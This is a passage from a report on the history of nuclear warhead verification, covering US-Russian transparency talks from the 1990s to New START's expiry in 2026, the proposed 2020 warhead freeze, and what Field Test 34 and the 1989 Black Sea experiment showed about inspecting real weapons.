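A similar dispute arose over the Russian storage facility at Mayak. The United States paid for much of its construction and wanted assurance that the plutonium kept there came from dismantled weapons. It proposed measuring the plutonium composition, mass, symmetry and size of the pits against agreed thresholds. Russia accepted visits and random inspections at the building, but it refused measurements to establish where the material came from and demanded equal access in the United States. In 1998 Russia's atomic energy ministry began recasting pits into solid two-kilogram spheres before storing them, after which their shape could no longer show that they had been part of a weapon.

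The Trilateral Initiative, which began in September 1996, brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors would make sure that surplus material from Russia and the United States never went back into weapons, so they did not have to prove that the material came from weapons. But many of the inspectors would come from countries without nuclear weapons, and neither Russia nor the United States could let them learn anything about a weapon's design. The information barriers described earlier came partly from this work and partly from Mayak. Pikayev notes that after more than five years of reported "constant progress" the three parties still could not agree how to balance verification against secrecy. The initiative ended in 2002 without an agreement to use the verification methods.

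Russia accepted foreign monitoring where it was paid to. Under a 1993 agreement, the United States was buying up to 500 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium from Russian warheads, diluted into reactor fuel. American monitors could watch the processing once the metal had been chopped up. Russia accepted the main monitoring provisions in 1995, the same year it walked out of the warhead talks. Bukharin and Luongo think it helped that Washington tied the provisions to cash advances of $100 million when the atomic energy ministry badly needed money. Even so, the Americans could not be fully confident that the metal came from dismantled warheads. As a rule of thumb, Pikayev writes, transparency in the 1990s worked best where there was more money and less sensitivity. Warheads were the most sensitive items, and nobody offered a comparable payment for access to the plants that dismantled them.

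### The laboratories take over

After the official talks collapsed, the US Energy Department approved a lower-profile exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories. It began in late 1995 with a workshop at Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two weapon design centres. A contract worth about $400,000 with Sandia National Laboratories followed in 1996. The Americans hoped, in part, to create well-informed advocates for transparency among Russia's weapon designers. The money also gave the Russian institutes a reason to take part, which the official talks had not done.

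By 1998 the programme's budget was $10 million a year, and staff from all four Russian dismantlement plants had attended a meeting. Everyone worked on hypothetical cases, using computer simulations and a table-top model of a dismantlement line. The programme's leaders believed that a system based on seals and radiation templates could be ready within 12 months of a political decision. That was probably optimistic, since other American laboratory experts called their analysis of templates "still preliminary" and some Russians doubted that templates would protect their secrets.

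The work also revealed practical difficulties that had little to do with detectors. The United States dismantled warheads at a single plant, Pantex in Texas, where all operations had to stop when foreigners visited. The Energy Department estimated that preparing Pantex for a first Russian inspection would cost $6 million. Russia used four plants, so inspecting every site would have opened up far more of the Russian complex than of the American one. Russian warheads also lasted only 10 to 15 years, about half as long as American ones, so the same plants had to keep rebuilding them, and inspectors would have interfered with that work.

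*Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, quotes the scholar Nancy Gallagher, who argues that without reliable political guidance, technical experts in such exchanges either avoid the central disputes or propose solutions that policymakers do not support. The laboratories could design a way to track a warhead through a dismantlement plant, but they had no say in whether American hedge warheads or Russian nonstrategic warheads would be sent there.

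Political attention both helped and hindered the research. After the presidents endorsed warhead transparency at Helsinki in 1997, security officials began to notice the research programme, which had been fairly obscure. In November 1998 the Russian security services interrupted the contracts, then slowed them down while the government reviewed them. Russian officials said that further work needed a formal agreement between the two countries. Fuller records that the American-funded research on warhead monitoring later became part of such an agreement, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange.

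### Helsinki and START III

Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki in March 1997, partly to discuss NATO's plans to admit new members in eastern Europe. They did not settle their dispute over this enlargement, and RFE/RL (1997) reported Clinton as saying that Yeltsin still thought it was a mistake. But they agreed on the outline of START III in the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997).

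The new treaty was to limit each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. It was also to include measures on the "transparency of strategic nuclear warhead inventories and the destruction of strategic nuclear warheads". These measures were meant to make deep cuts irreversible and to prevent "a rapid increase in the number of warheads". The second aim addressed Moscow's complaint about the hedge. The American concern received a weaker commitment, that experts would "explore, as separate issues" possible measures on sea-launched cruise missiles and "tactical nuclear systems".

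This statement is the closest the two governments have come to a treaty covering stored warheads, but its wording left much undefined. The presidents did not mention inspections or say how anyone would confirm that an object was a warhead. Pikayev points out that the text could be read as letting the two sides make their cuts irreversible through unspecified "technical and organizational measures" instead of by destroying warheads. The phrase "tactical nuclear systems" might mean only missiles and aircraft. Bukharin and Luongo report that American officials were themselves unsure what the statement meant, and that parts of the Russian bureaucracy kept resisting.

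The talks were also to start only "once START II enters into force". The US Senate had approved START II by 87 votes to 4 in January 1996, as the Federation of American Scientists' *START II Treaty* (1996) records, but the Russian parliament had not. Its members disliked a treaty that abolished land-based missiles with several warheads, the core of Russia's force, while letting the United States keep the ability to put warheads back on its own missiles. American air raids on Iraq in the winter of 1998–99 and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo that spring caused further delay. The parliament finally approved START II in April 2000, but the treaty could not take effect until the US Senate approved 1997 agreements related to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. Senate Republicans considered that treaty dead, and Clinton never submitted the agreements. The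 United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II.

Relations between Washington and Moscow mattered more here than in 1995. Disputes over Kosovo, NATO and missile defence held up START II, and START III could not begin without it. According to Pikayev, the United States privately hinted in 1996 at firmer limits on nuclear weapons in new NATO countries in return for openness about Russia's nonstrategic warheads. No agreement followed, because of the American election and Russian anger over NATO enlargement.

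Better relations might still not have been enough to produce an agreement. The two sides held consultations on START III, and in early 2000 the United States presented a draft protocol on warhead transparency, but according to the National Academies, the Russians were not interested. Washington had by then asked for such measures several times while both arsenals were large, which suggests that at least one side wanted them. But its proposals addressed its own concerns better than Russia's. Pikayev writes that Moscow was growing more reluctant because Russia's conventional forces had shrunk and it relied more on nonstrategic warheads to compensate. He adds that a weaker country has good reason to keep a stronger one guessing about its arsenal. He thinks American interest was fading too, because most forecasts had Russia's strategic force falling to the low thousands or even hundreds of warheads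 for lack of money, with or without a treaty, and Washington saw little point in making concessions to get those cuts.

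## Warhead limits in US–Russian diplomacy from 2002 to 2026

The next treaty dropped warhead transparency altogether. In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the following decade, whatever Russia did. Bush did not think this needed a treaty, but Vladimir Putin wanted one. The Moscow Treaty of May 2002 contained Bush's numbers and very little else.

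The Bush administration saw little need to verify Russia's cuts because it planned to make the American cuts anyway. START I inspections were also still running, and its officials regarded long negotiations over inspection rules as a leftover from the Cold War. Russian officials had wanted cuts that would be hard to reverse, but Washington insisted on its right to store the warheads it removed, so none of the Helsinki promise about destroying warheads survived.

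The treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2002 had no inspections of its own, even though relations were good. Russia was helping the American campaign in Afghanistan, and NATO set up a joint council with Russia four days after the signing. Hostility between the two governments therefore doesn't seem to explain why warhead checks were left out of treaties. Good relations seem to have reduced Washington's demand for verification more than they made it easier to agree on.

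The Obama administration wanted inspections, mainly to replace those it would lose when START I expired in December 2009. Negotiators started in spring 2009 and finished New START in April 2010, after the old treaty had lapsed. So the Secretary of State's answer to the Senate, that adding nonstrategic warheads would have taken much longer, was reasonable but incomplete.

When the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, it required the president to certify that he would seek talks with Russia within a year of the treaty taking effect. The talks were to address the gap between the two countries' nonstrategic stockpiles and to reduce those weapons verifiably. Like the Biden condition of 1992, this obliged the president only to try. Obama raised the subject, most publicly in a speech in Berlin in June 2013. Russia replied that it would consider nonstrategic warheads only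 together with American missile defences, American nuclear bombs in Europe and long-range conventional weapons.

The two governments held no negotiations on nonstrategic warheads between 2011 and 2020, a gap too long to be explained by lack of time. Russia had far more of these weapons than the United States, which was not offering to limit what Russia cared about in return.

### The proposed freeze of 2020

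New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021 unless the two presidents agreed to extend it by up to five years. Russia wanted the full five years without conditions. After criticising the treaty for more than three years, the Trump administration began serious talks in 2020 and insisted that China join them at once, but China refused.

By August the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, had dropped that demand. In return for a short extension, Russia would instead have to accept a political framework that verifiably covered all warheads, changed New START's inspection rules and allowed for China to join later. *U.S., Russia Hit Impasse on New START* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Moscow called this "absolutely unrealistic". Billingslea ruled out limits on missile defence, talks that included Britain and France, and the removal of American nuclear weapons from Europe. The administration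 would not say what it would offer beyond the extension, and it threatened to enlarge the deployed American force as soon as New START expired.

On 13 October Billingslea described a simpler American offer, to extend New START for some period if Russia agreed to freeze its total number of warheads, including nonstrategic ones. He claimed that the two governments had already agreed in principle "at the highest levels", after a meeting in Geneva between Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser, and his Russian counterpart. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the American description of the talks a "delusion", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Prospect for Arms Control Deal*. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the freeze was unacceptable and that the two sides would have to discuss it together with missile defence, space weapons and conventional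 strategic weapons.

On 16 October Putin proposed extending New START for at least a year without conditions. He did not mention a freeze, and O'Brien called the proposal a "non-starter" the same day. Four days later, in a statement printed in Interfax's *Russia agrees to mutually freeze number of nuclear warheads with U.S*, the Foreign Ministry changed its position and offered a one-year extension together with a political commitment by both sides to freeze their existing arsenals for that year. The offer applied "only and exclusively" if Washington attached no further conditions to the freeze.

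Both governments had now said they would accept a cap on all their warheads, which no treaty had imposed. But they had not agreed on how to define a warhead, what each side would declare, what data they would exchange or how to verify it.

The cap could have differed by a couple of thousand warheads depending on whether the definition included retired ones awaiting dismantlement. Estimates at the time put the American arsenal at about 6,000 warheads with retired ones included. The official American stockpile, which excludes them, was 3,748 in September 2023.

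Washington had some idea of the checks it wanted. *New START in Limbo Ahead of U.S. Election* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) cites a senior official who told *The Wall Street Journal* that each side should declare all its warheads, both in storage and on delivery systems of any range. Monitors would then stand outside the plants that produce warheads. They did not have to arrive immediately, but Russia had to agree to technical talks on how the system would eventually work.

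### What monitors at the gate could have checked

Monitors at the gates of warhead plants can in principle track a country's total stockpile without entering any bunkers. Once the country has declared its starting number, the stockpile can grow only if more warheads leave the plants than enter them. This method assumes that the declaration is true and that the country has no secret plants, and the monitors could not confirm either from the gates.

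The two countries had used the same approach for missiles at Votkinsk, but warheads are much smaller, and many would have been moving in and out. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, cites testimony by the head of US Strategic Command that Russia has about 4,600 warheads. If Russian warheads still last only 10 to 15 years, as they did in the 1990s, Russia has to rebuild or replace roughly 300 to 460 a year to keep that number steady. During a one-year freeze, monitors would have watched several hundred warheads go in and several hundred come out, in containers they could not open.

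The United States would have needed some way to tell which containers held warheads. It could have taken Russia's word for it. Otherwise, inspectors would have had to measure the containers, or at least confirm that the supposedly empty ones were empty. Confirming that a container is empty is easier, and New START inspectors already used a neutron detector for a similar purpose. Public accounts of the 2020 talks don't mention any such device, and the negotiators probably never got as far as discussing one.

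### Why the talks failed

Russia rejected monitoring outright. Ryabkov told Interfax on 22 October that the Americans seemed to want "verification for the verification's sake". He counted the one-year extension and the freeze as two Russian concessions and said Washington should now make one by dropping its demand for monitoring. On 28 October, O'Brien still said a deal was likely if the two sides could get through "the verification issues".

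They did not, and the American election on 3 November changed neither side's position. On 12 November Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov gave the fullest Russian account of what Washington wanted, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Fate of New START Hinges on Biden*. He said the Americans had demanded that Russia recount its warheads, check which category each belonged to and immediately place the plants that made them under control. American inspectors had sat outside Russian military plants in the 1990s, he said, and "There is no coming back to this system." The word "immediately" does not match what the American official had told the newspaper. Lavrov was presumably thinking of Votkinsk, a missile plant where American monitors stayed until START I expired in 2009.

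Each side blamed the other for the failure to meet. Billingslea said he had offered five times to meet and finish the deal, and that the Foreign Ministry had turned down every meeting (Reif and Bugos, 2021, *No Deal Yet as New START Expiration Nears*). Ryabkov replied that Russia had offered Putin's proposal 25 times.

There are good reasons to doubt that either government was entirely serious. Joe Biden had already promised to extend New START unconditionally if he won. Moscow could expect to get what it wanted without concessions by waiting a few months, and a freeze that nobody could check would have constrained it very little in the meantime. The American side had left only weeks to settle questions that would normally take months or years. Some sceptics suspected the administration of trying to shift the blame to Russia and China when the treaty expired.

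Washington put surprising weight on verifying a one-year freeze, apparently because it saw the monitors mainly as a precedent. If Russia had secretly built 100 extra warheads in that year, its stockpile would have grown by only about 2 percent, and in 1991 the first President Bush had accepted much larger Soviet promises with no checks. But the administration planned to use the extension to turn the freeze into a formal treaty that would include China, and Billingslea said afterwards that a cap on all warheads was now the minimum for any future deal with Russia. Fear of setting that precedent is probably also why the Russians were so determined to refuse the monitors.

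Even with those doubts, the episode is a useful test because an American government finally made its demand a condition of something Russia wanted. It counts against the idea that neither side ever asked for checks on whole stockpiles. Moscow did have little demand for checks, and would have been happy with a freeze without them. The other explanations are harder to test here. Relations were bad, though not bad enough to stop the two governments from agreeing on a freeze in principle. In the public accounts, nobody complained that instruments were immature, that American secrecy law stood in the way or that a particular device was untrustworthy. Russia objected to having any monitors at the plants, and the talks ended before those other problems could come up.

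### The end of New START

Biden took office 16 days before New START was due to expire, and he and Putin extended it to February 2026 with no conditions. The freeze and the monitoring proposal lapsed. American and Russian officials met three times in 2021 and early 2022 to discuss what might follow the treaty, but Washington broke off the meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine that February.

The inspections never resumed either. Both sides had paused them in spring 2020 because of Covid. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching American bases. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Before Russia would return, he wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine. He also wanted future talks to include the British and French arsenals.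 Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in response.

For the treaty's last three years, each side had to judge the other's warhead numbers from outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials, using only national technical means, concluded that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, but "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for parts of 2024.

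That is better than one might expect given how poorly satellites detect warheads, though still vague. The intelligence services presumably drew on much more than photographs. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, had put it one warhead under the limit, so loading two more onto a single missile would have broken the treaty, and no outside observer could hope to detect that. A buildup of several hundred would be easier to detect, and the officials were fairly confident on this point.

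In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally answered. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the two sides also discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi shortly before the treaty expired, which the Russian side confirmed and American officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

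Without New START, both countries could legally move warheads from storage back onto missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines. It has up to 800 more for its bombers. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea, plus hundreds on bombers. Loading the land-based missiles and submarines would take many months or years, but loading the bombers would take only days or weeks. The two deployed forces could nearly double, and all the extra warheads would come from stocks that the treaty had never covered. Russia had raised this problem in the 1990s when it objected to the American hedge, and by 2026 both countries faced it.

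### The "modernized" treaty and China

On the day New START expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Russia's lead in nonstrategic weapons was an "intolerable disadvantage". He named as priorities taking account of all Russian nuclear weapons and dealing with the rapid growth of China's arsenal.

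Both aims would make verification harder. A treaty on all Russian nuclear weapons would have to count warheads in storage, because Russia is generally thought to keep its nonstrategic ones there. The two sides would again face the questions about definitions, declarations and monitors that they failed to settle in 2020. A treaty with China would involve a country that has never accepted nuclear inspections of this kind.

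China has refused to join such talks for years, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. In July 2020 Fu Cong, who headed the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said China would take part only if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. At the time, the Pentagon estimated that China's warheads numbered in the low 200s. In 2026 Strategic Command estimated more than 600, and Lewis writes that China is on course for over 1,000 by 2030. China's argument has weakened as the gap has narrowed, but even 1,000 warheads would be less than a quarter of what Russia has now.

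China's position was the same on 16 October 2026, when Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026). Beijing has also been willing to halt arms control talks over other disputes. It held one round of nuclear talks with Washington in November 2023 and declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

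Russia had moved in a similar direction. Two days before New START expired, Ryabkov said that dialogue on strategic stability would require far-reaching changes in overall American policy towards Russia. In June he acknowledged some American signals of interest, but Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026) quotes him as saying that no such dialogue existed. During the Cold War and for some time afterwards, the two governments had mostly kept arms control separate from their other disputes. After 2022 Moscow openly refused to do so, and poor relations are therefore enough to explain why these years produced no new treaty, with or without warhead checks.

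### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces their four-point joint declaration. The first three points are about reforming the United Nations, producing more fuel and restraining the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

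They did not mention limits, warheads or verification, and they set no start date for the dialogue. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that he conceded the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer.

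One possible sign of movement came from China. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi, in a statement before the meeting, called for the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons but left out the usual condition that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts first. The omission may be meaningful, but it is more likely politeness from a summit host, since his own ministry had restated its refusal five weeks earlier. Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he will cut 2,000 weapons in return.

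Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed by the promise of a dialogue. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he notes that the three countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament. In early December 2026, no nuclear negotiations were under way between any of the three.

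### A limit that satellites can check

Two days after the summit, Lewis suggested that the new dialogue could discuss a political pledge with no inspections. Each of the three presidents would state that his country will keep to the old New START limit of 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two do. Each country would only have to provide a list of the systems that count toward the limit.

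He chose 700 because all three countries are already below it, so nobody would have to dismantle anything.

| Country | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers |
|---|---|
| United States (September 2022) | 659 |
| Russia (September 2022) | 540 |
| China (2025, estimate) | about 492 |
| China, if it loaded every launcher | about 642 |

The last row shows why the proposal could work without inspectors. China has built more silos than it has filled, and satellite images cannot always show whether a closed silo contains a missile. The resulting uncertainty of about 150 missiles would be a serious problem under a limit of 500 but would hardly matter under a limit of 700, because China would be below that limit even with a missile in every silo. Some disputes would remain, such as whether China's H-6N counts as a heavy bomber, but Lewis estimates that China has only about 20 of these aircraft.

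He also thinks a simple pledge would avoid a difficulty that arose in 2009. With START I about to expire, the White House proposed that both sides promise not to build beyond the treaty's limits for a while. Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could let in foreign inspectors. A pledge that satellites can check would not need inspectors.

The main objection, which Lewis accepts, is that the pledge limits launchers but not warheads. In 2022 Russia declared an average of nearly three warheads for each of its 540 deployed missiles and bombers. If China reached the same average with the 492 it has now, it would have about 1,400 deployed warheads, more than twice its whole present stockpile. It would need to build the warheads, and missiles that can carry several each, but the pledge would allow both. The United States and Russia could also put their stored warheads back on their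 missiles and stay within the limit of 700. Lewis answers that the limit is meant to allow time for talks before all three countries commit themselves to building more.

The Federation of American Scientists promotes a related idea, "cooperative technical means", in which countries would monitor one another's launchers and bombers with their own or commercial satellites, because on-site inspections are politically impossible for now. This too is mostly a way of counting delivery vehicles. Kimball goes further, proposing that the three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze their missiles and bombers and promise not to put more warheads on them. The warhead promise would address the gap in Lewis's proposal, but satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. Governments would have to trust one another not to add a few warheads, or let inspectors back in to check.

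## What tests on real nuclear weapons found

In 1967, the United States used real weapons to try to find out how much inspectors would have to see to be sure that an object was a warhead, and how many secrets they would learn in the process.

At the time the United States was offering to move 60,000 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. Moscow had rejected earlier versions of the offer and complained that they were not disarmament. In September 1965 the American ambassador to the United Nations therefore proposed that both sides get the uranium by destroying weapons in a demonstration. The Pentagon and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had a joint programme for testing disarmament ideas, set up in 1963 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. They used it to rehearse the demonstration in Field Test 34.

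### Field Test 34

Between June and October 1967, 26 inspectors followed 40 real nuclear weapons and 32 fakes through four American weapons plants. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) gives the results. All the inspectors were serving military officers except one, who had retired from the Air Force. All had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry and received ten days of training.

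The inspectors examined the objects in batches of 18 at Pantex, the Texas dismantlement plant. Plant staff then took each batch apart out of the inspectors' sight. Afterwards the inspectors watched the explosives burn, looked over the scrap metal in Kentucky, and checked the recovered plutonium in Colorado and the uranium in Tennessee.

Teams worked at four levels of access, each of which added to the one below.

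| Access | What inspectors could do with a weapon | Fakes caught | Real weapons recognised | All calls correct | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weigh and measure the outside | 3% | 85% | 49% | 34 |
| 2 | Look through access doors, use Geiger counters | 40% | 90% | 68% | 41 |
| 3 | Take photographs, measure neutrons and gamma rays | 53% | 92% | 75% | 60 |
| 4 | Study X-ray plates | 62% | 95% | 81% | 112 |

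The 49 percent is lower than the 56 percent inspectors would have scored by calling every object real, since 40 of the 72 objects were. Their instructions were to call an object real unless they had a reason to doubt it. At the lowest level they caught almost no fakes and still rejected 15 percent of the real weapons, which the agency attributed partly to guesswork.

The planners had designed the fakes to fail at different levels of inspection. A practice bomb held a ball of plutonium packed in foam plastic, and a Geiger counter would show radioactivity in the wrong place. A dummy artillery shell contained a uranium bar that a gamma-ray measurement should expose. In a modified Mk 28 bomb, a block of steel stood in for the second stage, with three kilograms of uranium-235 bolted inside, which should show up on an X-ray. The planners expected the fourth fake, a training warhead from a Hawk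 anti-aircraft missile, to pass every test. They expected inspectors with X-rays to catch 75 percent of the fakes. The inspectors caught 62 percent, so they missed some they had the tools to find.

After the field test, five teams from the weapons laboratories judged the same objects on paper. With the information inspectors would get from watching the whole disassembly, they made no mistakes. Some were still only 99 percent sure that the real weapons would explode with full force, because an error in a critical dimension can be too small to see and still spoil a weapon.

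Secrets leaked in ways that would be hard to predict. Empty shipping containers for pits were unclassified on their own, but inspectors used them to work out the size of the pits and deduce that some weapons were "gas boosted", a classified design feature. The length of an external antenna on one weapon revealed the frequency of its radar fuze. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis of the speck also revealed classified information.

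The counts in the table include repeats, since inspectors could learn the same fact at several plants. Without repeats, high-access inspectors saw 60 classified items and those with the lowest access saw 33. Greater access therefore nearly doubled the number of items seen, rather than tripling it, although the X-rays revealed some of the most sensitive ones.

Nobody had tried to hide anything during the test. The agency thought a purpose-built plant could protect most of the information if staff taped over antennas, crushed the scrap and blended the uranium. Inspectors with the lowest access would then learn only one classified fact, but they would have very little confidence that the weapons were real.

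### How the inspectors caught seven falsified measurements

The inspectors also had to check the recovered uranium and plutonium, using laboratories that the host controlled. The host falsified 187 of 504 measurements. Its staff adjusted one instrument by remote control so that it showed 2 percent more uranium-235 than a sample contained, and swapped a chemical for one of a different strength while the inspectors watched. The inspectors caught seven of the 187 falsified measurements, or 3.7 percent.

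A host's risk of being caught grows if it cheats repeatedly. If inspectors have an independent 3.7 percent chance of detecting each falsified measurement, their chance of detecting at least one in 20 is 1 − (1 − 0.037)²⁰, or about 53 percent. The agency therefore considered the detection rate "a substantial risk for the evader".

That calculation overstates the inspectors' skill, because only three of the seven detections came from their own alertness. They noticed two substitutions of material inside sealed glove boxes and correctly estimated the impurities that staff had added to a sample. Three more detections happened because a rigged instrument malfunctioned and showed far too little iron. A single team made all three of these, so they are hardly independent. After staff repaired the instrument, the trick worked again. The seventh came when a technician mentioned in front of the inspectors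 that someone had changed a part the night before.

Counting only the three genuine detections lowers the detection rate to 1.6 percent and the chance of catching at least one of 20 falsified measurements to about 28 percent. A real host would also have equipment faults and talkative staff, so the other four detections have some value as evidence. But a government with years to prepare would presumably make fewer mistakes, and even in this test the host got better at cheating over time.

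The last team, three professional scientists from Oak Ridge, caught none of 12 falsified measurements. Twelve measurements are too few to prove that experts do no better than others, since a team with the overall detection rate of 3.7 percent would miss all 12 about 63 percent of the time. But the experts were using the host's equipment, and skill helps little if the instrument gives the wrong number.

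Specialists who reviewed the test thought a host could overstate the uranium-235 by up to about 5 percent before skilled analysts would probably notice. On a transfer of 60,000 kilograms, that would be a shortfall of roughly 3,000 kilograms. The agency recommended giving inspectors their own laboratory.

Weighing everything that went in and came out did not help much either. In the worst case, the inspectors' totals for a batch differed by 800 pounds, which was only about 3 percent of the batch's weight but nearly as much as all the plutonium and enriched uranium recovered from it.

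### The trade-off between secrecy and confidence

The agency also asked a panel of anonymous weapons experts to score how valuable the information at each level would be to a foreign country. It compared their scores with the average share of correct calls, this time combining the results of the field inspectors and the laboratory teams.

| Access | Correct calls | Value of information revealed |
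|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 9 |
| 2 | 67% | 18 |
| 3 | 71% | 27 |
| 4 | 80% | 97 |
| Full view of disassembly | 100% | 445 |

Opening the access doors and allowing Geiger counters raised the share of correct calls by 14 percentage points and the score for information revealed by about 9 points. Adding X-rays raised the share by only 9 percentage points and the score by about 70 points. The last 20 percentage points of correct calls added nearly 350 points to the score. These scores are subjective, and a few panellists gave extremely high marks that pushed up the last figure, so the exact ratios mean little. But at higher levels of confidence, each further gain clearly required revealing much more information, and the agency concluded that inspectors would need complete access to be reasonably certain that real weapons were being destroyed.

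In Field Test 34, the people who judged a weapon also saw the data. The later work on attributes, templates and information barriers was an attempt to let people judge a weapon without seeing the data, which only a machine would process.

Attributes alone are a weak test of whether an object is a weapon. Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000), in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control*, write that the idea began with a "naive hope" that unclassified measurements would be enough to tell a weapon from a dummy. Weapon designs vary so much that a range wide enough to include them all also includes many objects that are not weapons. A device that checked only for plutonium would have passed one of the 1967 fakes, the practice bomb, and a device that checked only for enriched uranium would have passed another, the dummy Mk 28.

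Templates allow a much stricter comparison. For example, a detector moved along a weapon could measure the length and position of the parts inside. Kane and colleagues point out that two governments could not easily agree on an acceptable range for those lengths, because the range itself would be secret. With a template, the machine can compare the lengths precisely without either government writing a number into the treaty. These ideas reduce how many secrets an inspector needs to see, but the inspector then has to trust the machine. Field Test 34 had already shown how easily a host can rig a measuring device.

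### A Soviet warhead in the Black Sea

No foreigners took part in Field Test 34, but in July 1989 the Soviet government let American scientists place a detector on the launcher of one of its nuclear cruise missiles.

Sea-launched cruise missiles were then holding up the START negotiations. Fetter and von Hippel (1990) explain in *The Black Sea Experiment* that Moscow wanted to limit them and argued that inspectors could verify the limits. Washington, which was ahead in deploying them, said verification was impossible. The US Navy also opposed any inspection that would let Soviet officials onto its ships or show the public which ones carried nuclear weapons. The two governments had agreed at a summit in December 1987 to run joint experiments but never did. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged one with the Soviet Academy of Sciences instead. Cochran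 (2011), the physicist who led the American team, reports in *The Black Sea Experiment* that Mikhail Gorbachev made the warhead available over the strenuous objections of the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory.

The Soviet navy had left a single armed missile on the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The Americans put a germanium detector, which can separate gamma rays of very similar energies, on the launch tube about 70 centimetres from the warhead. Soviet officials had allowed them ten minutes, and a KGB officer was there to enforce the limit. The Americans added some "setup and calibration periods" and collected 24 minutes of data. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) identifies both uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in those data, and estimates that the same detector could probably have detected them from about four metres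 away.

Soviet helicopters could detect the warhead from much further away by counting neutrons. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in a paper also titled *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones and set an alarm threshold for each. From about 30 metres, the zone with the missile gave 6.9 counts per second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. From 76 metres it gave 2.9, barely above its threshold of 2.7. On the closer pass, a zone with no warhead, at one end of the ship, also just reached its threshold. Two other Soviet systems did not find the warhead. One of them, on a vessel alongside, could not distinguish it from the natural radioactivity of the cruiser's steel. Before the experiment, a Soviet academician had claimed that detectors could find warheads from kilometres away.

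The warhead on the *Slava* was easy to detect because the launcher was above deck and unshielded, and the Soviet team showed the Americans where the warhead was. A layer of tungsten inside the launcher could have hidden it, although inspectors could check for such a layer by shining gamma rays through the launcher. Nobody tried to present a fake as a real warhead. The experiment therefore showed that inspectors can detect weapon materials at close range when the host cooperates, but not that they can authenticate a warhead.

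The scientists also disagreed about how much the measurement had revealed. Fetter and colleagues tried to reconstruct the weapon from the spectrum and found that many designs fitted, with plutonium masses ranging from three to six kilograms. They concluded that measurements at a few places, lasting less than an hour, could not reveal sensitive design details. Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. According to Cochran, scientists at Lawrence Livermore had instead started with a library of American designs and looked for the best match. He heard that they had identified the warhead as a two-stage weapon of a type fuelled by highly enriched uranium.

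Cochran thought this did Soviet security no harm, and he may be right. But it is a serious objection to his team's conclusion, because it suggests that how much a spectrum reveals depends partly on what the reader already knows. A host trying to protect its secrets has to worry mainly about weapons laboratories, which have decades of designs on file and can work out a good deal more from a spectrum than a university physicist could.

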